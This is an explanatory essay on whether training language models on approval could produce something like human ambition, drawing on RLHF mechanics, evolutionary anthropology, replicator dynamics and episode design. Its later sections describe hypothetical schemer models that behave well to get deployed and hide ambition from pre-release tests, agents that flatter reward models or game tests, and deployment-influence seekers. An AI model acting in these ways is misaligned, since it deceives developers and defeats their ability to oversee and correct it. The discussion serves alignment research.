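# Human audiences and reinforcement-learning graders: which differences break the analogy with human ambition

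## What is the analogy between human ambition and training on approval, and what would break it?

Ambition is a lasting drive to raise one's standing or influence, beyond doing well at the task at hand. Evolutionary psychologists explain it by the groups humans evolved in, whose members remembered and ranked one another and shared or withheld food, help and mates accordingly. People who cared what others thought of them had an advantage.

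Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also use opinion to shape behaviour. A model first learns to predict text. It then writes answers, and its developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version of this training, the score is a proxy for human approval. If a long history of needing approval made people ambitious, training on approval might do something similar to a machine.

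How far that follows depends on how similar the two situations are. A person's *audience* is the other people whose judgments affected that person's prospects over a lifetime and, across generations, which traits spread. In training, the *grader* is whatever scores a model's output, whether a person, a test suite or another model.

### The argument in four steps

1. Evolution favoured people who won the approval of others.
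2. The result was a drive for rank and influence.
3. Training also favours models that win approval.
4. So models may acquire a similar drive.

Step 4 says only "may", as it should. The argument runs by analogy, and similar causes do not always have similar effects.

*Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasoning behind premise 1. People whom their group regards highly readily get food, territory, mates, allies and care in sickness, while others get less, and more slowly. Everyone therefore lived among people who were assessing them, and those assessments affected who left descendants. Over many generations, behaviour should have come to fit other people's standards, much as courtship fits what potential mates look for. These assessments are the closest thing to a grader in human prehistory. However, the study only collected data on what raises and lowers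 status now, from 2,751 people in 14 countries. The ancient selection pressure is part of the theory behind the study, and nobody can measure it directly.

Premise 2 requires a drive that lasts for years and carries over to new settings, not just a habit of pleasing people. An online essay, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that people have such a drive, because they follow career plans for decades, in surroundings their ancestors never knew, to become prestigious by local standards. Its author later called the post badly written and narrowed the claim. The remaining claim is that evolution can, at least sometimes, turn an abstract idea into a long-term aim. Sexual attraction responds to features that people can sense almost directly, such as smooth skin, but nobody can list comparable features for status, because its markers differ between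 cultures and keep changing.

Readers of the essay objected that "status" may just be the name people give to whatever they turned out to chase, in which case the match between drive and target is no achievement. This weakens the claim that evolution hit its target, but it does much less damage to premise 2, which requires only that people ended up with some durable and flexible drive. A stronger objection, from another reader, is that most people seem to have a loose collection of status-related motives, and perhaps only a few have status as a single goal. If so, "a similar drive" in step 4 could mean several things.

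### Status, prestige, dominance, reputation

*Status* is a person's rank in a group, which shows in deference and in access to things that others also want. In a restaurant kitchen, Ana has status if the other cooks let her use the good stove and choose her shifts first. Her status is *prestige* if they defer freely because of her skill or generosity, perhaps because she can rescue a split sauce and will teach anyone who asks. It is *dominance* if they defer because she can make things worse for them, for example by drawing up the rota and giving every Sunday shift to anyone who crosses her. *Reputation* is what others believe about someone from past conduct, carried into later dealings, as when Ana applies for a job across town and the owner has already heard about her.

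Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, distinguish the same two routes to rank: dominance, which comes from aggression, threats and intimidation, and prestige, which comes from competence or the ability to benefit others. Buss and colleagues use "status" more narrowly, for rank based on respect and regard.

The distinction between prestige and dominance reveals a weakness in the argument. People give way to a bully without approving of him, so selection for winning approval explains the pursuit of prestige much better than the pursuit of dominance. If human ambition owes much to fights and threats, then premise 1 explains only part of what premise 2 describes, and a training process that faithfully copied the approval part would still leave out the rest. This is an inference from the definitions, and it counts against the most alarming reading of step 4.

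### How developers train a model on approval

The procedure behind premise 3 is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the early recipe used for InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tuned a text-predicting model on roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples, which taught it to answer questions instead of continuing them.

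Next came the comparisons. People looked at two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one, and developers used such choices, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a *reward model*: a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the gap between two numbers yields a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

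The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. In this model, each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r gives the version above. A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a hundred points to every response would leave the probabilities the same.

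Developers fit the scores by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded choices. The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below, which also produces a larger correction.

In the last stage the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the *policy*, writes responses to a further batch of prompts (31,000 in the InstructGPT work). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

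E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The first term is the average score. The second term penalizes drift. KL measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and a larger β keeps it closer. The starting point was a model of human writing, so the penalty also keeps the policy close to whatever that model had learned from people's books and arguments, including ambition.

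The reward model r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x. It has no separate input for who answered, what they answered before, or whether those answers held up. The same response to the same prompt therefore gets the same score whether it comes from a model with a long run of excellent answers or from one that has just produced a string of fabrications. A human audience works more like r(x, y, h), where h is everything it remembers about the speaker. A developer could paste a track record into the prompt, and a long conversation already contains the earlier turns, but in both cases the history enters as text in x. Paired comparison does resemble ranking, but it ranks two answers to one question, regardless of the standing of whoever gave them.

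The grader also sums up its judgments more crudely than an audience does. Buss and colleagues expect people to have many separate mechanisms for judging others, because a good hunting partner and a good spouse need different qualities. According to Lambert, a reward model at best compresses many different preferences into one number.

Premise 3 is also out of date, because leading developers no longer follow InstructGPT's three stages. The open recipe Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly on checkable reasoning problems, with preference-based reward models added near the end for polish. Several 2026 systems train separate specialists by further reinforcement learning and then merge them into one model; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Much of a current model's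 training is therefore closer to taking an exam than to winning approval. Flattery can't raise a model's score on a test suite, though the model can still game the tests. A safer version of premise 3 is that training favours whatever scores well with the grader, and human approval is one grader among several.

### Is training like evolution, or like growing up?

Premises 1 and 3 both say that a process "favours" approval. Evolution did this over thousands of generations by changing which inborn traits people had, while a training run changes a single network answer by answer. Researchers disagree about which human process training resembles, and the analogy's predictions depend on which one it is.

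| | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' learning algorithm | natural selection | the genome's recipe for a brain that learns |
| A training run | many generations | one person's upbringing |
| The grader's score | descendants left | inborn pleasures and pains |
| The trained model | a newborn with inborn drives | an adult |

The right-hand column follows *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In his analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code engineers write, learning within a life corresponds to training, and a thinking adult corresponds to the finished agent. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers. Byrnes was asking how people would build a general artificial intelligence, not what it would want.

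Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also applies the point to values. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) observes that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through the learning process and reward circuitry, which produced those values together with the surroundings a person grew up in. Someone who already knows the circuitry and the upbringing would learn nothing more about that person's values from the evolutionary history behind them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, acts on the model's own thinking, as learning does in a human brain. A large network is also closer in size to a brain than to a genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts. Human learning provides more evidence than evolution as well, because humans evolved only once, while billions of people have grown up with slightly different wiring and experiences,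 and researchers can still watch it happen.

Pope's last reason bears most directly on ambition. He argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because none of them had the concept. They therefore didn't vary in how much they valued it, and selection had nothing to act on. This is his reply to people who cite contraception as evidence that selection failed to make humans value what it selected for. Ancestral humans could, however, see approval on each other's faces, and a language model has read a great deal about it. Pope doesn't apply his reasoning to approval, but it implies that a learner is far more likely to come to want approval than our ancestors were to want genetic fitness.

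He put roughly 60% of the weight on human learning as evidence about how training shapes values, 4% on evolution, and the rest on everything else, from economics to machine-learning results. He said he hadn't considered these numbers very deeply, and in a later edit he moved much of the weight to machine learning itself.

On this view, the four-step argument compares the wrong things. The right comparison for a model in training is a child rewarded with praise, and the question is what such children grow up to want. Pope's fairly comforting answer is that people mostly come to value the sort of thing they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs does not later want a world without them. He does not say that people come to value the reward signal itself. Most people would not press a button that flooded their brain with reward but killed a family member.

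The main reply is that both processes select on behaviour, and that this matters more than the level at which they work. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a model as a bundle of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, so patterns that aim at something correlated with being strengthened will tend to spread. One of the paper's examples is a pattern that aims at having developers say good things about the model. This is premise 1 again, with patterns in place of genes and influence in place of descendants. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), makes the human comparison explicitly and lists status-seeking among the motives that ancestral conditions selected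 for and that lead to different lives today.

Pope later argued that evolution offers no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI capability that outruns efforts to keep it safe. In a second reply, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* argues that everyone would have been reassured if humans had turned out to pursue their genetic fitness consciously and determinedly, so the actual outcome must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope responds that an observation supports a general cause only if it would have been less likely without that cause. He argues that evolution would have produced the human result anyway because of its peculiar set-up, in which selection acted on genes and each death wiped out what the individual had learned. He adds that shared causes can have quite different effects when the surrounding mechanisms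 differ.

Pope is right on the narrow point, at least as a matter of logic, that a likeness counts only as far as the mechanism carries over. Behavioural selection meets that standard because it is a mechanism that does carry over, but it doesn't determine which of many well-selected motives a model will end up with. Mallen and Shlegeris grant that the starting point left by text prediction still strongly influences current models. The follow-up goes further and allows that reflection, meaning a system's own reasoning about what it wants, might turn out to be the dominant cause. It also attributes a huge share of human motivation to culture, which if true weakens premise 2 as well.

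Even if the evolutionary reading is right, it need not imply a bad outcome. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* compares natural selection with someone who breeds moths for a light colour. The breeder selects for lightness, and "fitness" only measures how strong that selection is. Evolution likewise selected particular traits, different ones at different times, and people still largely pursue the things those traits were for. If a developer keeps the criterion fixed, the model should do what it is selected for even more reliably. On this view, selection for approval would produce a model that seeks approval, and a desire for power would need a separate explanation.

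Training can be compared to human evolution or to learning within a lifetime, and for ambition the two comparisons mostly answer different questions. Evolution explains why people find approval rewarding, through an inborn signal that Byrnes calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Developers skip that stage because they write the reward themselves. Learning within a lifetime is the better guide to what develops from the reward once it exists. Evolution is still relevant because developers also test finished models, releasing some and reworking others. This *outer-loop selection*, which chooses among whole trained models by their results, resembles breeding more than upbringing. A feature such as reward through descendants therefore belongs only to evolution, while memory of past conduct mattered in both evolution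 and lifetime learning.

### What the analogy might predict

"A similar drive" covers at least three outcomes, and they call for very different amounts of alarm.

The mildest motive is a *wish for approval*. A model with this motive tends to give responses that people will like, and it is satisfied when they are well received. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger: natural selection made people care a great deal about food, and today an inexpensive meal satisfies them. Such an unintended desire is not dangerous in itself, but it becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the developers' control.

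That leads to *efforts to influence the evaluator*, in which the model flatters, hides a flaw, or tampers with a test instead of improving the work being judged. Training can encourage this even if the model has no ambition. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that satisfies only the correct ones earns less than one that satisfies all of them and also uses flattery to raise the reward model's score.

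The third outcome is *open-ended pursuit of standing or power*, and it is the only one that should be called ambition. No particular score is enough, and the aim extends beyond the task and the people judging it. A person may want rank for its own sake or because it helps with something else. Mallen and Shlegeris are mostly worried about machines with the second kind of motive. They use *schemer* for a system that has a long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and behaves well in training because good behaviour gets it deployed, where it can gain power to pursue that goal.

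A model that enjoys approval, a model that manages its graders and a model that is biding its time may all write the same agreeable answer in training, because that answer scores best. The follow-up post stresses that their behaviour can diverge drastically once they are in use. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a *kludge* of narrow motives that each fit part of the training and together produce a high score without any overall aim. This resembles the loose bundle of status motives that most people may have. A chatbot's flattery is therefore decent evidence that training pushed it towards approval, but only weak evidence that it has a larger aim.

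### Three tests for a missing feature

Differences between an audience and a grader are easy to list. Graders do not gossip, form alliances or marry. A list of that kind settles nothing, since a copy can lack many features of the original and still work. A missing feature breaks the analogy for a given outcome only if it passes three tests:

1. Human ambition depended on the feature.
2. Training really lacks it.
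3. Nothing else does its work.

To pass the first test, a feature must have been essential to human ambition, not just present while ambition evolved or able to strengthen it. The second test is easy to misjudge if you know only the textbook version of RLHF, in which one prompt and one response make up an entire episode (the stretch of behaviour whose consequences can affect the reward that reinforces it). Developers now also train models on long tasks with many steps. For the third test, substitutes may come from outside the reward, for instance from the human writing a model learned to predict. The answers can also differ by outcome, since a feature might be essential to the pursuit of power but irrelevant to a wish for approval.

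Faces are a good trial case because human approval came with an expression and a tone of voice, and a reward model has neither. Developed ambition can do without them, since people chase prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anybody, as the essay on status points out. Byrnes, in a comment on that essay, thinks the drive still has to start with in-person dealings and then spread to similar situations. If he is right, faces pass the first test. They also pass the second, since a text-only grader shows no expression. They fail the third because a child has to perceive someone's approval before that approval can reward anything, whereas a reward model's score goes straight into the update. The score fills the role of the smile, so the lack of faces doesn't break the analogy for a wish for approval.

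Even if the analogy breaks, a model could still be ambitious. The schemer that Mallen and Shlegeris describe doesn't need ancestors, rivals or a liking for praise. It might want a very large number of paperclips and seek power because power would help it get them.

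## Does training pay for anything as evolution paid for rank?

Evolution could produce a drive for rank only if people of higher rank left more surviving children, on average, over many generations. Nobody can count the children of Stone Age hunters, but anthropologists can check whether high-ranking people have more children in living societies with little contraception or modern medicine.

### How much rank paid

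The largest collection of such counts, *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), covers only men. It pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. It measured status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by outcomes ranging from wives and affairs to births and surviving children. Higher-status men had greater reproductive success overall, with a correlation of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31).

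The same method gave 0.80 for dominance rank and mating success among male nonhuman primates. The paper's abstract reports this number and the human figure of 0.19 as ordinary correlations (r), but the results section reports them as Fisher's Z, a scale that stretches high correlations. Converting them back to r leaves the human figure at 0.19 but lowers the primate figure to about 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that rank accounts for, which is about 44% among the other primates and about 4% among men, so rank does have a benefit in humans, but a small one.

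Many foraging bands had no chiefs and little property, so one might expect rank to have mattered for reproduction only once people took up farming. The data don't support that. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. Herders came out higher, at 0.29, but on only 15 associations. It also made little difference which kind of status a study had measured. The effect did depend on the outcome, and on whether some men had several wives:

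| Effect of men's status on | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status mostly brought men more mates and more births, and did little to keep their children alive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi think this suggests that status-seeking evolved more for mating than for parenting, although they note that many children die of causes no father can prevent.

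Even a correlation as small as 0.19 can change a species over many generations. Breeders estimate the change per generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by the strength of selection on it. Suppose the correlation is entirely causal, the standard deviation of men's number of surviving children is half the mean, and the trait that raises rank is 20% heritable. (The last two numbers are invented.) The trait then rises by 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.02 standard deviations per generation, and by half that if it has no effect on how many surviving children women have. After a hundred generations, which is less than three thousand years, the average man would have as much of the trait as a man at the 97th percentile had at the start, or at the 83rd if the rate is halved. The trait's disadvantages would probably have stopped the rise well before that.

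### Bullies, statesmen and mothers

Premise 1 of the analogy was about approval, but a man can hold rank without being approved of. The best-studied case is the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) measured dominance as the ability to win a fight between two men and prestige as influence over the community. Dominant and prestigious men both had more children within marriage than other men their age, more affairs, more help from allies and more deference from competitors, but only the prestigious men had fewer children die. Prestigious men also married women who had their first child earlier, and this was the strongest link between status and reproduction in the analysis.

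Prestige therefore helped in more ways, but dominance helped too, so approval alone can't explain the whole benefit of rank. The balance may differ elsewhere. *Polygyny without wealth* (Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues, 2015) studied the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo Basin, and found that men who had ever had two wives at once had about 1.3 more living children than other men, after adjusting for age. They weren't significantly taller or stronger, but they were more popular, as measured by a game in which people gave away sticks of honey. Only ten men in the study had been polygynous, and the honey game included just five of them.

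Researchers know less about rank among women, partly for practical reasons. The 2011 study left women out because Tsimane women tend to be wary of unrelated men and its lead author was a 30-year-old man, as he explained in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*. For *Mother’s social status is associated with child health in a horticulturalist population*, Alami, von Rueden and colleagues (2020) had residents of one village rank photographs of their neighbours by whose voice carried most weight in community debates. Influential mothers didn't have more births, but their children were healthier. In the statistical model, the chance of a common illness at a check-up was 40% for the child of a high-influence mother and 64% for the child of a low-influence one. A father's influence made no clear difference once the model included the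 mother's. If rank gave women a reproductive advantage, it seems to have done so through the survival of their children, where men's rank had the least effect.

All of this is correlational, and the causes could run the other way. A mother with a sick child may miss the meetings at which people gain influence, though Alami and colleagues checked attendance at two meetings and found no sign of this. Large families may also confer status. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the women Tsimane women name as role models are those with the most children. Health, body size or a big circle of relatives could raise both rank and family size without any striving. The reproductive benefit also varies from place to place. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but warriors among the Waorani, who live in much the same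 way, did not.

The evidence that evolution favored a *drive* for rank is even weaker, since none of these studies measured how much anyone wanted status. But higher rank went with greater reproductive success in many different societies, and people do want status. A modest reproductive advantage, sustained over many generations, is a reasonable but unproven explanation for that desire.

### What such a payoff selects for

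Evolution rewarded rank however people reached it. For Tsimane men, the routes include oratory, hunting and, more recently, the skills needed to deal with markets and towns, while women's standing depends more on work ethic, trustworthiness and the care of children. If a village started to admire good Spanish instead of hunting, a general interest in whatever the neighbours admire would still help a person gain rank, while a fixed habit of hunting well would be useless. A reward that stays the same while the routes to it change should therefore favour flexible motives over fixed habits.

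The evolutionary benefit of rank also had no obvious upper limit. A person can eat enough, but in early states and empires kings and sultans used extreme rank to gain access to very large numbers of women. The benefit was relative too, so if everyone in a village becomes twice as good at winning allies, nobody moves up, and the next small advantage is worth as much as the last. Ambition was still limited by other people, who gang up on those who try to dominate them.

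### The same equation, with a different quantity in it

Biologists describe this kind of selection with the *replicator equation*. If x is a variant's share of the population, f its fitness and f̄ the average fitness, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

A variant grows when it does better than average, and it grows faster if it is already common.

Reinforcement learning can follow the same equation. Suppose a model chooses among several behaviours, and training has given each one a number η, called a logit. A *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities: the share of behaviour i is e^(η_i) divided by the sum of such terms over all behaviours. Now let training raise each logit at a rate equal to the reward r_i which that behaviour earns. Differentiating the softmax gives

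dx_i/dt = x_i(r_i − r̄)

which is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. *Natural policy gradient*, a method that measures the size of a training step by how much it changes the probabilities, works in this way.

If two behaviours each start at 50%, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the average reward is 0.8. The first behaviour's share then grows at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per unit of time, and the second's shrinks at the same rate. When the first reaches 75%, the average reward has risen to 0.9 and growth has slowed to 0.075. The first passes 90% after about 5.5 units of time, then approaches 100% more and more slowly.

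Ordinary policy gradient differs slightly from the replicator equation because it multiplies each logit's change by the behaviour's current probability, as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). At 50% each, this halves the growth rate to 0.05, but the effect is far larger for rare behaviours. If the better behaviour starts at 1%, it grows at about 0.004 under the replicator equation and about 0.00008 under ordinary policy gradient, some fifty times more slowly. Real training runs also take finite steps based on sampled answers, so neither equation describes them exactly. But the resemblance extends beyond textbook methods, since *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, also takes the replicator form.

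Under both equations a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero. In evolution, mutation supplies new variants, but training can reinforce a behaviour only after the model happens to produce it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models never tried some ways of cheating that would have raised their scores, and so finished training without learning them.

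The arithmetic of selection carries over rather well from evolution to training. But the two processes differ in what f measures, which the equation doesn't specify.

In a village, rank increased fitness, f, without anyone having to score it, because it brought allies and spouses, and these brought children, who counted toward f automatically. In training, the reward, r, is whatever the grader scores. Suppose a coding agent sometimes just fixes the bug, and sometimes also talks the user into giving it administrator rights over the whole project. If the grader is a test suite and both versions pass, they earn the same reward, so training gives the second habit no advantage. If the extra rights help the agent pass more tests later in a long task, the second habit will spread, but only as far as it helps with the tests. Training would reward rank itself only if somebody wrote a reward for it,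 or if the grader gave higher scores to models that seemed important.

The lack of a ceiling on human ambition mostly fails to carry over to training too. A test suite has a top score, and once every answer reaches it, each reward equals the average (r − r̄ = 0) and selection stops. A reward model has no such maximum, so selection can continue until the penalty for drifting from the starting model balances it. Developers can also add harder tasks, but these require more skill rather than higher standing.

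Success in training is still relative in a sense, because a behaviour's score is compared with the average score, r̄. A behaviour that scores 0.8 becomes less likely if the alternatives average 0.9. But the alternatives are other ways the same model could answer. When the grader scores each answer separately, a behaviour can't gain by making another answer worse, as an ambitious courtier might gain from a rival's disgrace.

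### Can ambition spread without being paid for?

The variants in a training run are tendencies inside one network rather than separate organisms, and strengthening one can strengthen others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a simple demonstration using a small language model fine-tuned on transcripts from two invented characters. "Alice" answers quiz questions correctly if they carry the label A and refuses if they carry the label B. "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels, and after this fine-tuning the model answered as each character about half the time.

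The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions alone and rewarded only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Nobody had rewarded the name Alice or the refusals, but both spread because they accompanied correct answers to A questions. The pattern held in several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

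Geneticists call the same effect *hitchhiking*, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Ambition could enter a model this way even if training never rewarded rank. If people who work hard and carefully also tend to want promotion in the human writing a model learned from, training that rewards careful work might strengthen both traits. This is a conjecture, since Barzdukas and colleagues tied their traits together by hand and warn that natural failures may look quite different. Nobody has shown that diligence and ambition are linked in this way in a real model.

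One tendency in a model might do careful work because the task calls for it, and another because careful work leads to more responsibility. If their answers are identical, so are their rewards. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them then stays the same. Barzdukas and colleagues proved in a simplified model that, under ordinary policy gradient, whichever of two equally good tendencies starts out more common pulls further ahead for as long as worse ones remain. In either case, which motive ends up more common depends on the mix the model had before reinforcement learning, not on the reward.

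By the three tests for a missing feature, a reward for rank itself seems important to open-ended human ambition, and ordinary training lacks one. A wish for approval doesn't need such a reward, because the grader's score is enough to reinforce it. Two things could substitute for a reward for rank. One is hitchhiking, in which a trait is reinforced because it accompanies rewarded behavior. The other is selection among finished models, which is closer to how rank helped our ancestors reproduce.

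### Deployment as a kind of reproduction

A model can't have children, but its developers may release it, run many copies of it, keep it in service or use it to train a successor. Mallen and Shlegeris treat "influence through deployment" as the counterpart of fitness. Causes of this influence include reward during training and outer-loop selection through tests before release.

Seeking reward can conflict with being selected for deployment. A model that chases reward by any means may score well in training and then fail a test that it never trained on. Developers can also run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward takes the offer, and its developers then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that cares about being deployed refuses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*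 calls this second type a *deployment influence seeker*, because it wants to be selected for its own sake, even if that means less reward. This is much closer to ambition than a desire for high scores is. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that repeated testing and retraining would also favour models that behave well in order to protect their existing goals from change. It considers this moderately likely, but still expects models that care only about the current episode to be the most common reward-seekers.

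For this to work like evolution, though, the candidates would have to differ in ambition, pass those differences on, and go through many rounds of selection. The process seems to meet each of these conditions only weakly.

Checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a training run, share most of their history. Choosing the best of sixteen can promote a trait that one of them already has, but building up a trait that none of them had takes repeated rounds of selection, with inheritance between them. Natural selection had thousands of generations to do this, far more than the handful of successive models that developers have. *Population-based training*, which replaces the worse networks in a group with copies of the better ones during training, would provide more rounds.

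What a model inherits from its predecessor depends on what the developers do. A million running copies of a released model don't count as a million offspring, because they all have the same weights and don't affect the next model unless somebody feeds their results back into training. A successor that starts from the old weights inherits nearly everything, and one that learns from the old model's answers may pick up whatever habits show in them. Much less carries over if developers start afresh on new text. The merged specialists that Lambert describes in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are an intermediate case, since several trained networks contribute to one that survives. However, developers train those specialists for their skills, so a desire for influence would not help a specialist unless that desire improved its work.

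Developers also select for a narrower set of traits than a village did. A dominant Tsimane man could gain from other people's fear of him. A model can't intimidate the people who decide whether to release it in the same way, at least while they can still switch it off, and visible attempts to gain power count against it. It can gain only by being useful and well liked, or by seeming so, so being deployed resembles gaining rank through prestige and hardly resembles gaining it through dominance. An ambitious model could still be released if it hid its ambition carefully, because tests that screen out obvious cases can miss concealed ones.

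It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Mallen and Shlegeris argue from incentives, without counting cases. Measuring the strength of this selection would require developers' records of which checkpoints they rejected and why, and a way to tell whether the models they kept had cared about being kept.

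## Why would a system graded one episode at a time care about the next?

People usually have to give something up to gain standing, and the benefits come later. A hunter who gives meat away eats less that evening and gains allies later, if at all. Evolution could still favour the habit because natural selection acted on the results of a whole life. A model's reward may cover only one conversation or task, so it is much less obvious why training would favour a sacrifice made for a later conversation.

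### Why a second meeting makes generosity pay

The standard model of the human case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single meeting, each person does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

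Now suppose they keep meeting, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff today. This *discount factor* can stand for patience, for the chance of another meeting, or for both. Suppose also that each cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Cooperating throughout is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

whereas defecting earns T once and P ever after, which is worth

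T + δP / (1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting only 9. At δ = 0.2, defecting is worth more, at 5.25 compared with 3.75 for cooperating. Biologists call this *direct reciprocity* because the person who received the favour returns it, whereas in indirect reciprocity third parties who have heard about the favour return it.

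The formula describes people who can work out their interests, but trial-and-error learners face much the same threshold. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learners that remember one round of a game in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b. Permanent retaliation supports cooperation when the discount factor is above c/b, which is the formula above with T = b, R = b − c and P = 0. This arrangement broke down when learners were very patient and rarely experimented. In simulations they more reliably learned a forgiving strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection for one round and then returns to cooperation. A shorter punishment deters less, so the threshold rises to c/(b − c). With c = 1 and b = 3, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2.

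A learner whose reward stops at the end of the encounter has a discount factor of zero. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma requires the discount factor to reach a threshold, which is always above zero because the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). Such a learner therefore has no incentive to cooperate, even if it knows the partner will be back, because nothing that happens at the next meeting affects its reward for this one.

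### Where does an episode end?

Developers can't make a model disregard later consequences just by calling something an episode. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which developers give a reward. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update could have depended on anything after the run ended.

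The two often coincide, since developers tend to reset everything between one task and the next. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, provide a case where they don't. They trained a small language model on sets of three attempts at the same task, for example three games of noughts and crosses against an opponent with a fixed style of play. They call each game an episode. But the reward for each game is its improvement on the game before, and apart from discounting these improvements add up to the score of the last game alone:

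R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

The intuitive episode is one game, but the incentivized episode, the span over which training gives the model reason to optimize, is three. The model therefore has little reason to win the first two games if losing them teaches it how the opponent plays.

Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match a single transcript. If a model does some work and then answers a question about whether it cheated, and each part earns its own reward, the transcript contains two episodes. Several transcripts can also form one episode if they share a reward.

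A model can still end up with a goal that extends beyond the episode, even if training doesn't push it towards one. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows. A model whose goal is to get coins within ten minutes and one whose goal is to get coins for all time may collect equally many, in which case training gives neither a direct advantage. Similarly, evolution can't have selected anyone for consequences a trillion years away, because it has run for only a few billion, yet some people try to influence the future on that scale.

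### An agent that can help its future self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test for a push of this kind. The title's "auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system changes its own future inputs, as a news recommender might by changing what its readers like. In the test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

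| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that values the next reward at more than half as much as the current one should cooperate. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which means that an agent working as intended should ignore future rewards and defect. Frequent cooperation is therefore a sign that something in the training favours future reward anyway.

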